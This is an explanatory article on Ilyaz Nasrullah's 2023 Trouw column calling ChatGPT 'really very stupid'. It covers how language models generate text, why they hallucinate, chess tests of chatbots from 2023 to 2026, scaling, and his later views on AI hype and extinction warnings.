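# Ilyaz Nasrullah's Trouw columns on ChatGPT and generative AI hype

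## Who Ilyaz Nasrullah is and what the columns are

Ilyaz Nasrullah is a Dutch computer scientist, digital strategist and technology columnist for the national daily *Trouw*. Much of his public work since late 2022 concerns generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from many examples. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that converses in fluent written language. Nasrullah responded in 2023 with a column headlined "Val niet voor de hype, ChatGPT is echt heel dom" ("Don't fall for the hype, ChatGPT is really very stupid"). Later that year he made a podcast and essay series, *Welkom in de AI-fabriek* ("Welcome to the AI factory"), in which six Dutch experts answered questions about AI.

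Hype is when the public expects more of a technology than the evidence supports. The headline therefore makes a claim about the public as well as the software, and either claim can be true without the other. A capable product can still be oversold, and expectations that look inflated one year can look modest three years later if the product improves quickly enough.

### Background and general position

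Nasrullah earns his living partly as an adviser. *ir. Ilyaz Nasrullah*, an undated profile from Speakers Academy, the bureau that offers him for lectures, says he advises start-ups, large companies and governments on digital strategy. The profile gives him the title "ir.", which Dutch graduates of university engineering programmes put before their names. *Ilyaz Nasrullah*, from DEN, a Dutch institute that helps cultural organisations use digital technology, adds universities to his clients and also mentions technical and management jobs. He sits on DEN's Supervisory Board and on the board of Cybersoek, an Amsterdam organisation that helps people acquire digital skills.

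*Ilyaz Nasrullah*, a speaker's profile for the PublicSpaces conference, states his general view of technology most plainly. PublicSpaces is a Dutch coalition that wants an internet built on public values. Nasrullah considers innovation useful and necessary, but he objects to the unspoken assumption that every innovation is progress by definition. His stated aim is to use technology in a way that works for everyone. On this view, the maker of a new product still has to show what it improves and for whom.

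He makes the same point in the lectures he offers. One is about "human-centred innovation", and according to Speakers Academy, he says the term's very existence shows how seldom innovation centres on people. He cites research that finds innovation aims at efficiency instead, and compares examples of systems designed around an organisation with examples designed around the people who use them. In a workshop on algorithmic decision-making, participants first act as the algorithm themselves, and Nasrullah then explains when an organisation can use such a system and when it certainly should not. At DEN he raises a similar point about museums, theatres and other cultural institutions. He argues that digital change affects how they earn money, and that the open question is how to make sure everyone gains from it, including the artists and other makers.

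### The writing and talks on generative AI

The 2023 column is the earliest documented piece. Pascal Wiggers (2025) discusses it in *Prachtige onbetrouwbare technologie* ("Wonderful unreliable technology"), his inaugural lecture at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, where he leads a research group on responsible IT. He dates the column only to 2023 but places it shortly after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests early in the year. He quotes the headline and one sentence, about the nonsense ChatGPT produced when it had to play chess. The rest of the argument is in the column itself, which Wiggers consulted on *Trouw*'s website in August 2025. Searches for it may need both spellings of the columnist's surname, because Wiggers writes "Nazrullah" in his introduction and reference list and "Nasrullah" in his chapter on chess.

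A headline is weak evidence of what a columnist thinks, since at most newspapers an editor writes it, but here there is some confirmation in a lecture Speakers Academy advertises. It is called "Alles wat Big Tech niet vertelt, maar jij wel moet weten over kunstmatige intelligentie" ("Everything Big Tech doesn't tell you but you need to know about artificial intelligence"). According to the bureau, Nasrullah says in the lecture that AI is impressive but much dumber than the audience thinks. He also dismisses two claims that large technology companies make about their own product: that AI could exterminate humanity, and that it will bring humanity a glorious future. The lecture is meant to help people judge when a tool such as ChatGPT is worth using.

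"Impressive" is a concession that the headline lacks. The profile is undated, so it is unclear whether he softened his view after the column or had thought this all along. It is also a sales text for a speaker. Still, it shows that he was willing to use the word "dumb" under his own name outside the newspaper, and that he meant it relative to what people expected.

Nasrullah's series *Welkom in de AI-fabriek*, produced jointly by *Trouw* and the radio station BNR, followed in the autumn of 2023. Its first episode, Trouw's *ChatGPT wordt niet veel beter meer* (2023) ("ChatGPT won't get much better"), came out on 21 October. The expert in that episode was Wiggers, who quoted the column two years later.

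The record for 2025 consists of panel discussions. On 10 April Nasrullah spoke at the Erasmus Data Summit in Rotterdam, in a session on preventing digital exclusion and misinformation. His fellow panellists included Gabriele Jacobs, a professor of organisational behaviour, and Manon den Dunnen, who works on new technology for the Dutch police. The organiser, Erasmus University Rotterdam's Erasmus Centre for Data Analytics, describes the session in *Did you enjoy the Erasmus Data Summit?* (2025) but attributes no particular remark to him.

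He returned on 26 June for a debate about how far universities should depend on large technology companies. The other panellists were the university's chief information officer, the national technology officer of Microsoft in the Netherlands and a former director at Spotify. ECDA's *Academic Autonomy in the Digital Age* (2025) reports that the panel as a whole thought complete independence from the big companies unrealistic, and recommended clear rules, joint purchasing by universities and European alternatives where those exist. These conclusions are compatible with Nasrullah's view of innovation, but they were a compromise by a panel that included a Microsoft executive, so they may not reflect his personal position. PublicSpaces also lists him as a speaker for its 2026 conference.

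Of Nasrullah's technology columns, the 2023 piece is the one that Wiggers took up. The later talks and profiles contain no evidence that Nasrullah changed his mind about ChatGPT.

### How a chatbot produces text

Whether "really very stupid" is a fair description of ChatGPT depends partly on what kind of thing it is. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Wiggers explains the principle with a sentence he has put to many audiences: "Do you take milk or sugar in your ..." Most people answer "coffee", and a smaller group answers "tea". A language model similarly computes a probability for every word it could write next and then picks one.

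The figures below are invented for illustration, and they treat four words as the only candidates, where a real model has tens of thousands.

| Next word | Sentence on its own | Same sentence, lower "temperature" | After "A cup of tea would be nice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 70% | 88.5% | 3% |
| tea | 25% | 11.3% | 96% |
| cupboard | 3% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| shopping trolley | 2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

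The program picks each word at random according to the probabilities, because always taking the most likely word would make its prose dull. With the probabilities in the first column, it would write "coffee" seven times in ten and occasionally "shopping trolley". A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words. At a temperature of one half, the program squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 100% again, which makes the most likely word even more likely and nearly eliminates the very unlikely ones. The last column shows the effect of context. "Tea" becomes almost certain once somebody in the conversation has asked for it.

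A whole answer comes from repeating this step. The program adds the chosen word to the text and computes the probabilities again for the next position. After "coffee" a question mark is likely, and after the question mark an invisible sign that marks the end. The probability of a complete continuation is the product of the steps:

P(word 1, word 2, word 3) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2)

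If "coffee" has a probability of 0.70, the question mark after it 0.95 and the end sign 0.90, this exact ending has a probability of about 0.60. Each word the program writes becomes part of the context for all the words after it, so the program continues from a strange early choice as it would from any other text.

Models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments about the size of a syllable. The first ChatGPT could take a few thousand of them into account at once. By 2025, Wiggers writes, hundreds of thousands to a million were common, enough for entire documents. Most of those earlier tokens have no bearing on the next one, so the model uses formulas called attention heads to link each token to the earlier ones that matter for it. In the example, one attention head might connect "sugar" with "tea" in the previous sentence, while another detects the word "or", which shows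 that two nouns belong together. The model stacks attention heads in layers, and each layer processes the output of the one below. Wiggers puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how strong each link is.

Those numbers start out random, and training adjusts them, so nobody sets them by hand. The developers have the program guess the next token in an enormous collection of existing text, including news articles, blogs, scientific papers, computer code and digitised books. The text already contains the right answer at every position, so no one has to label anything. A common measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "tea" and the model gave it 25%, the error is 1.39; at 50%, it is 0.69. The training procedure changes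 every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this for months on thousands of specialised processors.

The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at conversation. Wiggers recalls that GPT-3, the model from 2020, had difficulty producing more than a few coherent sentences. A chatbot is a language model trained further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Developers first train the model on many examples of questions with good answers. Then people rate its output, typically by choosing the better of two answers to the same question. They consider whether an answer is helpful, harmless, honest and coherent, and whether it does what the user asked. Wiggers estimates that collecting enough ratings takes tens of thousands of working hours. Even these ratings can't cover every possible conversation, so the developers train a second program to predict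 the human scores and use its predictions to adjust the chatbot.

### Why fluent text can be false

Nothing in this procedure checks sentences against reality. Training on text rewards the model for matching what people wrote. The ratings do include honesty, but raters can only mark down errors they notice, and a confident, well-organised answer makes a good impression even when it is wrong. Training favours true statements indirectly, because when many texts agree on a fact, the true continuation is usually also the likely one. When the training text is sparse or the question rests on a mistake, the most likely continuation may be a hallucination, a false statement that the chatbot presents as fact.

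In one of Wiggers's Dutch examples, ChatGPT was asked about King's Day falling on Friday the 13th and answered that superstition was no reason to panic. The reply sounds like a sensible answer to an anxious question, but it misses that King's Day is on 27 April and so can't fall on the 13th.

Several models also named female prime ministers of the Netherlands, which has never had one. One was Wilhelmina Drucker, supposedly in office from 1948 to 1958. Drucker was a well-known feminist who died in 1925, and the dates belong to an actual prime minister, Willem Drees. The model probably combined a plausible name with a plausible term of office, which both appear in Dutch historical writing but never together. Once the opening words implied that such a woman existed, a name and dates were the natural continuation.

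Wiggers concludes that fabrication is standard behaviour rather than a temporary defect, because the program strings words together in the same way whether the result is true or false. He finds it more remarkable that the result is so often useful. The program also reproduces patterns that nobody would want. When he asked ChatGPT in early 2023 to complete "if a man is a construction worker, then a woman is ...", it filled in "a housewife".

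All this supports Nasrullah's warning against mistaking confident language for knowledge, but it gives weaker support to the word "stupid". Wiggers holds that language models have no notion of meaning. He cites the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, who in 2021 called them "stochastic parrots", machines that repeat patterns from their training text with an element of chance. Yet he also reports that larger models perform better, fairly consistently and predictably, and that nobody knows exactly why they can do as much as they do. Predicting text can also require more than a feel for phrasing. For example, a model can predict the next word of a worked sum more reliably if it can do the sum. The training method alone therefore does not show how much a given model can do, and people have to find out by trying it, as Nasrullah did when he had ChatGPT play chess.

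## The chess test and what later tests of chatbots found

In the sentence Wiggers quotes from the 2023 column, Nasrullah wrote that ChatGPT began to talk all kinds of nonsense in assertive language right after the first move of a chess game. Chess suits this kind of test because anyone who knows the rules can check whether a move is legal. Wiggers was not surprised. GPT-3.5 had no doubt learned from websites full of chess lessons and annotated games, so it could copy the jargon without knowing the board, the rules or any strategy.

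*ChatGPT is great, just not at chess*, an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, describes a similar game in which ChatGPT played a series of absurd illegal moves against Levy Rozman, an International Master with a popular YouTube channel.

Nasrullah's game is good evidence that ChatGPT could not play chess properly when simply asked to, since a competent player does not break down on move two. It does not prove that the model was incapable of chess, because a different prompt might have worked.

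The game also shows that a chatbot can fail while sounding confident, but one game can't show how often this happens. By contrast, in *I played a game against ChatGPT*, an undated post by a user of the chess site Lichess, the program warned that it did not play chess, and the user had to trick it into starting.

The claim that ChatGPT is therefore "stupid" has the least support, because it judges the chatbot's general intelligence by its failure at one task. By the same reasoning, Deep Blue would be a genius because it beat the world chess champion in 1997, even though it could do nothing but play chess.

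### The 2023 tests

In 2023 users found that the wording of the request made a large difference. In ordinary conversation, the GPT-3.5 chatbot could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. When users gave it the full list of moves at every turn, it played legally for 20 to 30 moves, probably because a bare list of moves looks like the game records in its training text.

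In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a related model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Slatton (2023) had earlier reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead. He rated the new model at about 1800 on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess. It beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting he rated at 1700, lost respectably at one he rated at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move.

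Elo ratings predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76. Ratings are comparable only when they come from the same pool of opponents, so Slatton's estimate and the later figures below do not form a single ranking.

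Carlini (2023), a computer scientist, ran a more thorough test in *Playing chess with large language models*. He connected a language model to Lichess so that anyone could play it. For each move, his program sent the model a game record in the usual notation, headed with the names of Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and the model predicted what came next. It beat Carlini, who describes himself as a casual player. He played a few dozen games in positions that had never occurred online before, so the model can't have been copying whole games.

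Carlini had not seen an illegal move in at least a few thousand moves. If there were 3,000, a standard statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate below about 1 in 1,000. To play legally, the model has to take account of what the opponent could do next, because a player may not, for example, leave the king open to capture.

Carlini also gave the model several thousand chess puzzles taken from real games. It solved one rated 2600 but failed some trivial ones. He then kept the positions the same but replaced the moves that led to them with bizarre ones. This makes no difference to an ordinary chess program, but the language model did only half as well. Carlini suggests that the model may have predicted weak moves because strange play usually comes from weak players, or that the odd sequence may have made it lose track of the board.

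He found a similar effect with a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. The model replied by moving its own king out, which is one of the worst replies available. People who play this opening are rarely serious and their opponents often copy them, so the model's reply was a good prediction of what a human would do.

These results contradict the idea that a text-predicting program cannot play chess. They are weaker evidence against Nasrullah's own observation, because he used a different model. Wiggers notes that Turbo-Instruct's training instructions may have included chess. He also recalls conspiracy theories that language models were secretly using a chess computer.

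The column's description stayed accurate for some time for the chatbots that most people used. In November 2024, Willison (2024) reported in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that the blogger Dynomight had found most language models terrible at chess, with Turbo-Instruct the exception. Dynomight theorized that presenting the game as a conversation made the moves much worse.

### Chess results from 2025 and 2026

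In 2025 the engineer Robert Caruso set ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot against a 1979 chess game for the Atari 2600 console, and both lost. In the IBM article *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, Hong recounts how sceptics took the result as proof that generative AI was all talk. Caruso's test was as informal as Nasrullah's and has the same limits.

A much larger test followed in August 2025, when Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle held a tournament for eight general-purpose language models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes it as a knockout exhibition, with a separate all-play-all competition to decide the ranking. Each knockout match lasted up to four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 won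 all three of its matches 4–0. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* notes that the programs were designed for everyday use.

Twelve games are too few to measure strength reliably, so the ranking is better evidence. The models received the game as text, without tools or software to check their moves, and each pair played more than 40 matches. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and the runner-up, xAI's Grok 4, 1395. By the formula above, o3 should score about 84% against Grok 4. A rating of 1686 would make o3 a reasonable club player, but Carlsen, who commented on the tournament, is rated above 2800.

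One likely reason for the progress is that o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wiggers compares these steps to scrap paper, because the model can refer back to them, try several options and recover from mistakes. Developers strengthen this reasoning with tasks that a computer can set and mark. Wiggers's examples are puzzles, mathematics, programming and chess itself, where a chess program can do the marking.

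By February 2026, newer models had overtaken o3's generation. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking, well ahead of the previous Gemini models. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, but the ranking is public.

Other recent work shows uneven progress. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) asked several models for moves and counted the answers that were not in valid chess notation. The last column below adds the calculated chance that a model would get through 40 moves without such an answer, if each move carried the same independent risk.

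| Model | Answers not in valid notation | Chance of 40 valid answers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 97% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.67% | 76% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.07% | 97% |
| Gemini | 0.47% | 83% |
| Claude Opus | 14.4% | 0.2% |

These percentages cover only the form of the answer. A correctly written move can still break the rules, and the study counts those moves as illegal too. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the table, wrote something that looked like a chess move 99.8% of the time, so the form of its answers would have given a reader almost no warning of a bad move. Nasrullah had likewise noticed that ChatGPT's assertive prose gave readers little warning of its mistakes.

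*LLM CHESS* (2025) had more than 50 models play 30 games each against an opponent that picks legal moves at random, and only those that did well went on to face a chess program. The first round was partly meant to find models that leave games unfinished because they fail to follow simple instructions, since researchers still could not assume at the end of 2025 that a language model would finish a game.

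The highest rating belongs to Queen, a hybrid that researchers at Princeton released in October 2026. It is a small language model that explains its moves in words and has a rating of 2697, about grandmaster level. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen contains a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which rates 2987 by itself. Without that network, the language model's rating fell to 514 and it lost all 32 of its games. This is weak evidence of what the largest language models can do alone, since Queen is much smaller and its designers built it to rely on the network. But it shows that a good explanation of a move doesn't prove that the language model found the move itself.

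### Wiggers's reply to the column

In his October 2025 lecture, Wiggers used the column to open his chapter on why generative AI works at all. He replied to Nasrullah that the days of "assertive nonsense" at chess were over. He added that the experts at the August tournament agreed the models were still far weaker than professionals and chess computers. Carlsen said he occasionally played ChatGPT out of boredom, and he won easily.

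The tournament results support Wiggers's view of the best models. The later studies suggest that he overrated the rest, since one well-known model still gave malformed answers to one in seven chess questions.

Wiggers did not extend his verdict to other subjects. He illustrated his view that fabrication is standard behaviour by giving o3 a version of the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time. In the usual version, the wolf eats the goat, or the goat eats the cabbage, if the farmer leaves them alone together. Wiggers left that rule out, so the farmer needs only five crossings, three to carry everything over and two to come back.

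The model immediately gave the usual solution with seven crossings. Wiggers suggested that this might be too complicated and asked it to think longer. After 42 seconds, it answered that no shorter route existed. It gave the five-crossing solution only after another request, when it acknowledged that it had added the missing rule itself.

This is very close to what Nasrullah described, and it came from a model that had just won a chess tournament. It was a single trial, so it shows that the error happens but not how often. A model can make this error and still be capable in other areas. Wiggers reports that models like o3 solved mathematical problems well enough to astonish mathematicians, and in 2026 AI proved conjectures that had been open for decades. He borrows the term "jagged frontier" from the business professor Ethan Mollick for this mixture of strong results and elementary mistakes,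 which users cannot predict.

Nasrullah's own emphasis has moved in the same direction. On 10 October 2026 he discussed his new book, *Dit is AI* ("This is AI"), on the radio. NPO Radio 1's *De valse belofte van kunstmatige intelligentie* (2026) ("The false promise of artificial intelligence") introduces him as someone who thinks AI will not live up to expectations. In the conversation, summarised in NPO Radio 1's *Kunstmatige intelligentie belooft veel, maar is volgens Ilyas Nasrullah minder intelligent* ("AI promises much but is less intelligent, according to Ilyas Nasrullah"), he argued that chatbots can sound expert without being reliable, and said he prefers the name "content generator". The programme's example was a Canadian mountaineer who asked a chatbot for advice on a route and had to be rescued by helicopter. Nasrullah's objection depends on how often chatbots are wrong and whether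 users can tell, so better chess play does not answer it.

### Why chatbots guess

In OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both the training and the testing of language models encourage guessing. Their account also helps explain why chess improved faster than general reliability. The rules of chess are the same in every game, so a model can learn them from many examples, but a stranger's birthday follows no rule. If the birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little to distinguish the true date from the other 364. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only that training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

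A model could still avoid a false answer by responding "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

The paper's remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a test wants answers only from models that are more than *t* sure, where *t* is a probability. A wrong answer then costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is *p*, the expected gain from answering is:

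p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, for instance, a model loses three points for an error, so it does better to abstain when its confidence is 60%.

OpenAI's announcement of the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The usual scoring puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. Subtracting one point for each error gives o4-mini a score of −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

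The comparison qualifies Wiggers's remark that fabrication is standard behaviour. Developers can reduce fabrication considerably by having a model decline more questions, but the newer model still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Wiggers himself cites research by the AI company Anthropic that found mechanisms inside a model for separating familiar from unfamiliar information, though they are far from flawless. His example is a GPT-4o reply that named a female Dutch prime minister and then added in brackets that she was hypothetical.

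### Errors in answers about the news

SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult, so its error rates are a poor measure of how often chatbots err in everyday use. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) came closer to measuring this. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including the Dutch NOS and NPO, judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave the answers in 14 languages.

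The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

The 45% includes true answers with bad sources, so it is not a rate of fabrication. The 20% is closer to one, though it includes facts that had gone out of date. The broadcasters also have an interest in how chatbots use their journalism, and they tested versions from 2025 that the companies have since replaced. Even so, their test is far stronger evidence for Nasrullah's warning than a game of chess, because it covers several products and thousands of answers on a subject where many readers would not notice mistakes.

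## The 2023 expert interviews and the claim that ChatGPT would improve little

Nasrullah's chess game showed that the chatbot made mistakes, but not why it made them or whether the next version would too. In the autumn of 2023 he interviewed six Dutch experts for *Welkom in de AI-fabriek* about how ChatGPT works, what it would do to jobs and whether AI could wipe out humanity.

The opening episode, Trouw's *ChatGPT wordt niet veel beter meer. Waar komt dat door?* (2023) ("ChatGPT won't get much better. Why is that?"), lasts 41 minutes and covers how ChatGPT works. Its guest, Pascal Wiggers, suited the subject. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Pascal Wiggers* lists responsible AI and automatic speech recognition among his fields. Speech recognition relied on predicting words long before ChatGPT did, and in his 2025 lecture Wiggers cites his own 2008 work on the role of context in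 predicting words.

He was also more hopeful about ChatGPT than Nasrullah was in the column. In January 2023 he was preparing an information session for lecturers, and in Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *What does ChatGPT mean for higher professional education?* (2023) he urged them to consider the opportunities as well. The article calls ChatGPT a "super-smart chatbot", around the time *Trouw* was calling it very stupid.

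An expert like this can explain a failure that a columnist can only observe. But listeners can't tell from six guests how many other specialists would disagree. Knowing how a language model works also isn't enough to predict how good the next one will be, because that depends on how much companies spend and on methods they may not have published, which outside researchers can only guess at.

### Whose forecast it was

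The title presupposes the forecast and concerns only the reason for it. *Trouw*'s episode listing names Wiggers as the expert and *Trouw* and BNR as the producers, but it does not attribute the forecast to anyone. It is therefore safest to attribute it to the producers, who published the title.

Wiggers's later position is much more cautious, though he may have changed his mind in the intervening two years. In the lecture, he says the large technology companies are betting that bigger models with better tools will keep becoming more reliable. He also asks whether their grand predictions are mostly meant to keep attracting investment, and concludes that it is too early to know.

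Nasrullah has come closer to the forecast. Uitgeverij Nieuwezijds describes his 2026 book, *Dit is AI*, as an explanation of why AI does not meet the high expectations and will not in future. In *De AI-bubbel*, a 2026 HP/De Tijd interview about the book, he asks whether he should watch passively while hundreds of billions go into "speculative technology".

This forecast differs from the one in the 2023 title. AI could improve enormously and still disappoint people who see it as the new philosopher's stone, which is how NPO Radio 1 described the mood in October 2026. A forecast about expectations is hard to test because expectations tend to rise as the technology improves. Similarly, Wiggers says that once a computer masters a task that seemed to require intelligence, people call the result brute computing power and set a higher standard for intelligence. The forecast in the 2023 title is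 easier to check because it concerns how good ChatGPT itself would become.

### Why a slowdown looked plausible

Two arguments for the forecast were available in 2023, and each appears in what Wiggers or Nasrullah said later. One concerns cost. Wiggers reports that a model's performance depends fairly predictably on its size, the amount of training text and the computing time, and that a clear improvement takes roughly ten times as much of them. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. A common form is:

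avoidable error = starting error × R^(−a)

The avoidable error is the part of the prediction error that a better model could remove, R is the factor by which resources have grown, and *a* is a small number that researchers measure in experiments. If *a* is 0.05, for example, ten times the resources leave 89% of the avoidable error, and a thousand times the resources leave 71%. That thousandfold increase would take a developer from a $100 million model to a $100 billion one. On these assumptions, progress must slow once money, chips or text runs short.

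The other argument, which Nasrullah makes in NPO Radio 1's *Kunstmatige intelligentie belooft veel*, is that chatbots use large amounts of training data to predict which words go together but do not understand what they say. If they only predict words, more training should make the imitation smoother without adding much real ability.

### How the models improved anyway

The cost argument assumes that a small reduction in error brings a small gain in ability. Yet Wiggers notes that some skills appear only in models above a certain size. For instance, models with around 100 billion parameters can write simple code, while smaller ones can't do it at all. Unlike smaller models, GPT-3 could carry out new tasks from just a few examples in the user's request, and this discovery made ChatGPT possible.

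Arithmetic may explain part of this. If a problem takes ten steps and one wrong step spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden new skill, and someone who tests a model just before the jump will underestimate its successor.

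Developers also found ways to improve models without making them bigger. GPT-2 had at most 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than 100 times as many. The largest 2025 model that Wiggers mentions, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, has 2 trillion, about 11 times as many as GPT-3.5. Companies often keep the size of their models secret, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that size accounts for less of the progress after ChatGPT than before it.

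The most important addition was probably step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3 could hardly solve puzzles that needed several steps when users asked for the answer directly. In 2022 researchers found that adding an instruction such as "let's solve this step by step" made it write out valid intermediate steps, and its accuracy rose sharply. Developers then trained models to work this way without the instruction. The makers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 describe how it wrote down a wrong step in a mathematics problem, then wrote "Wait" and tried another approach. Wiggers reports a second scaling law, which is that results improve the longer a model can write out steps and explore options. A developer can therefore improve the answers by using more computing time on each question, without training a larger model.

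Models also learned to use other programs. Toolformer, a research model from February 2023, learned when to call a calculator or search Wikipedia from a handful of examples per tool. It performed some tasks as well as a much larger model. Tool use became the basis of agents, systems that carry out whole tasks such as writing a report or booking a trip. The science journalist Bennie Mols adds that training on video, sound, mathematics and computer code as well as text turned language models into more general systems.

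Researchers had published both step-by-step prompting and Toolformer before the episode came out in October 2023. Few people could have known then how far these methods would develop, but a forecast based only on the cost of larger models did not account for them.

### Prediction and understanding

Research into how language models work internally also weakens the second argument. Wiggers describes a study in which Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model internally arrived at "Texas" before it produced "Austin". When it wrote poetry, it selected possible rhyme words before it began the line that would end with one of them. A plain description of next-word prediction would not lead anyone to expect these intermediate steps. Wiggers himself concludes that "stochastic parrot" is too simple a label.

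He nevertheless denies that the models really reason, and cites *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple. They gave reasoning models classic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved the simple versions, but their performance collapsed as the puzzles grew. Critics objected that the researchers had set very strict criteria for success.

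The objection has some force. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023. A solver that knows the method but slips once in every thousand moves would finish without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Failure on a long puzzle is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the method. Wiggers's river-crossing puzzle is better evidence of a deeper problem, because the model answered a familiar question instead of the one he had asked.

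Wiggers's stronger argument is that a language model has no body and no experience of the world. It can design a spoon from thousands of examples, but it has never held one and has no sense of what using it is like. This may well be true, but we can infer little from it about how much ChatGPT could improve, because plenty of useful work, including most of mathematics, doesn't require that kind of experience.

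### The record since 2023

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence against the forecast. Wiggers notes that by 2025, reasoning models such as o3 had astonished mathematicians. In 2026, AI proved conjectures that had been open for decades. OpenAI makes both o3 and ChatGPT, so o3's results are directly relevant to the title's claim.

Mathematical results also avoid a problem with judging chatbots that Nasrullah raises in the NPO Radio 1 interview. He describes the Eliza effect, people's tendency to attribute human qualities to computers, and argues that users readily imagine a human conversation partner because chatbots use human language and sometimes say "I". Someone who finds the latest ChatGPT cleverer than the previous version may only be responding to a more polite tone, which has no bearing on whether a mathematical proof is correct.

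Progress is harder to judge on work that can't be checked automatically. Wiggers mentions a test by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence in which readers had difficulty telling AI stories from those of established writers and rated a GPT-5 story highest. He also cites Ethan Mollick's estimate that AI-written research reports were approaching the level of a master's or beginning doctoral student.

Wiggers also describes limits that remained in 2025 despite this progress. He argues that statistical models lean strongly towards the average and cope badly with exceptions, since a pattern becomes more ingrained the more often it occurs in the training data. They also have only a limited ability to establish what they know, so they interpret new information within their own framework.

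Models can improve enormously despite such limits. The forecast in the title was wrong, and so was the inference that a model that lacks understanding won't improve further. But an organisation still needs people to detect a model's mistakes if the model can't reliably do so itself.

### Jobs and existential risk

The forecast also matters for the series' questions about jobs and human extinction. If ChatGPT had stayed at its 2023 level, its effect on work would have depended mainly on how people used a tool that wrote fluently but unreliably. Wiggers argued in 2025 that the effects would be large even if progress stopped at that year's level, because technology could now automate mental tasks on a large scale for the first time. He left open whether this would transform work and education or only change people's tasks, as new tools have always done.

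In his 2026 comments on work, Nasrullah raised a problem that better models would not solve. He told NPO Radio 1 that he objects to politicians having AI write important speeches, because the public expects personal involvement at such moments and checking a text is different from thinking about the message. He does see value in AI that helps detect cancer early, if people test it carefully. The publisher's description of his book also highlights the exploitation of the data workers behind AI. Wiggers gives an unpleasant example of this work, in which people have to talk with a model about the darkest subjects to teach it what it must not say.

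The series appeared during a political argument about AI and human extinction. In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Superintelligence on the loose"), an article for the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, Van Heezik (2023) described how a lobby concerned with extinction was influencing British and American AI policy. Critics told the magazine that the focus on extinction mainly benefited the large technology companies.

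Nasrullah sides with the critics. The NPO Radio 1 broadcast *Bangmakerij over AI is onterecht zegt Ilyaz Nasrullah* (2026) ("Scaremongering about AI is unjustified, says Ilyaz Nasrullah") followed a series of warnings from Silicon Valley, including one from a former OpenAI researcher that AI could destroy humanity. Nasrullah calls the warnings exaggerated marketing. He says people overestimate what AI can do, and that the danger comes from the people behind the technology.

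A company may profit from making its product sound powerful, but the warning can still be true, and a researcher who has left the company has a less obvious motive to exaggerate. The claim that people overestimate AI has become harder to defend since 2023, at least for mathematics. Nasrullah's concern about the people in charge does not depend on that claim. More capable AI would give them more power, so progress since 2023 makes that concern more urgent.

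## Company marketing and the Dutch response to ChatGPT

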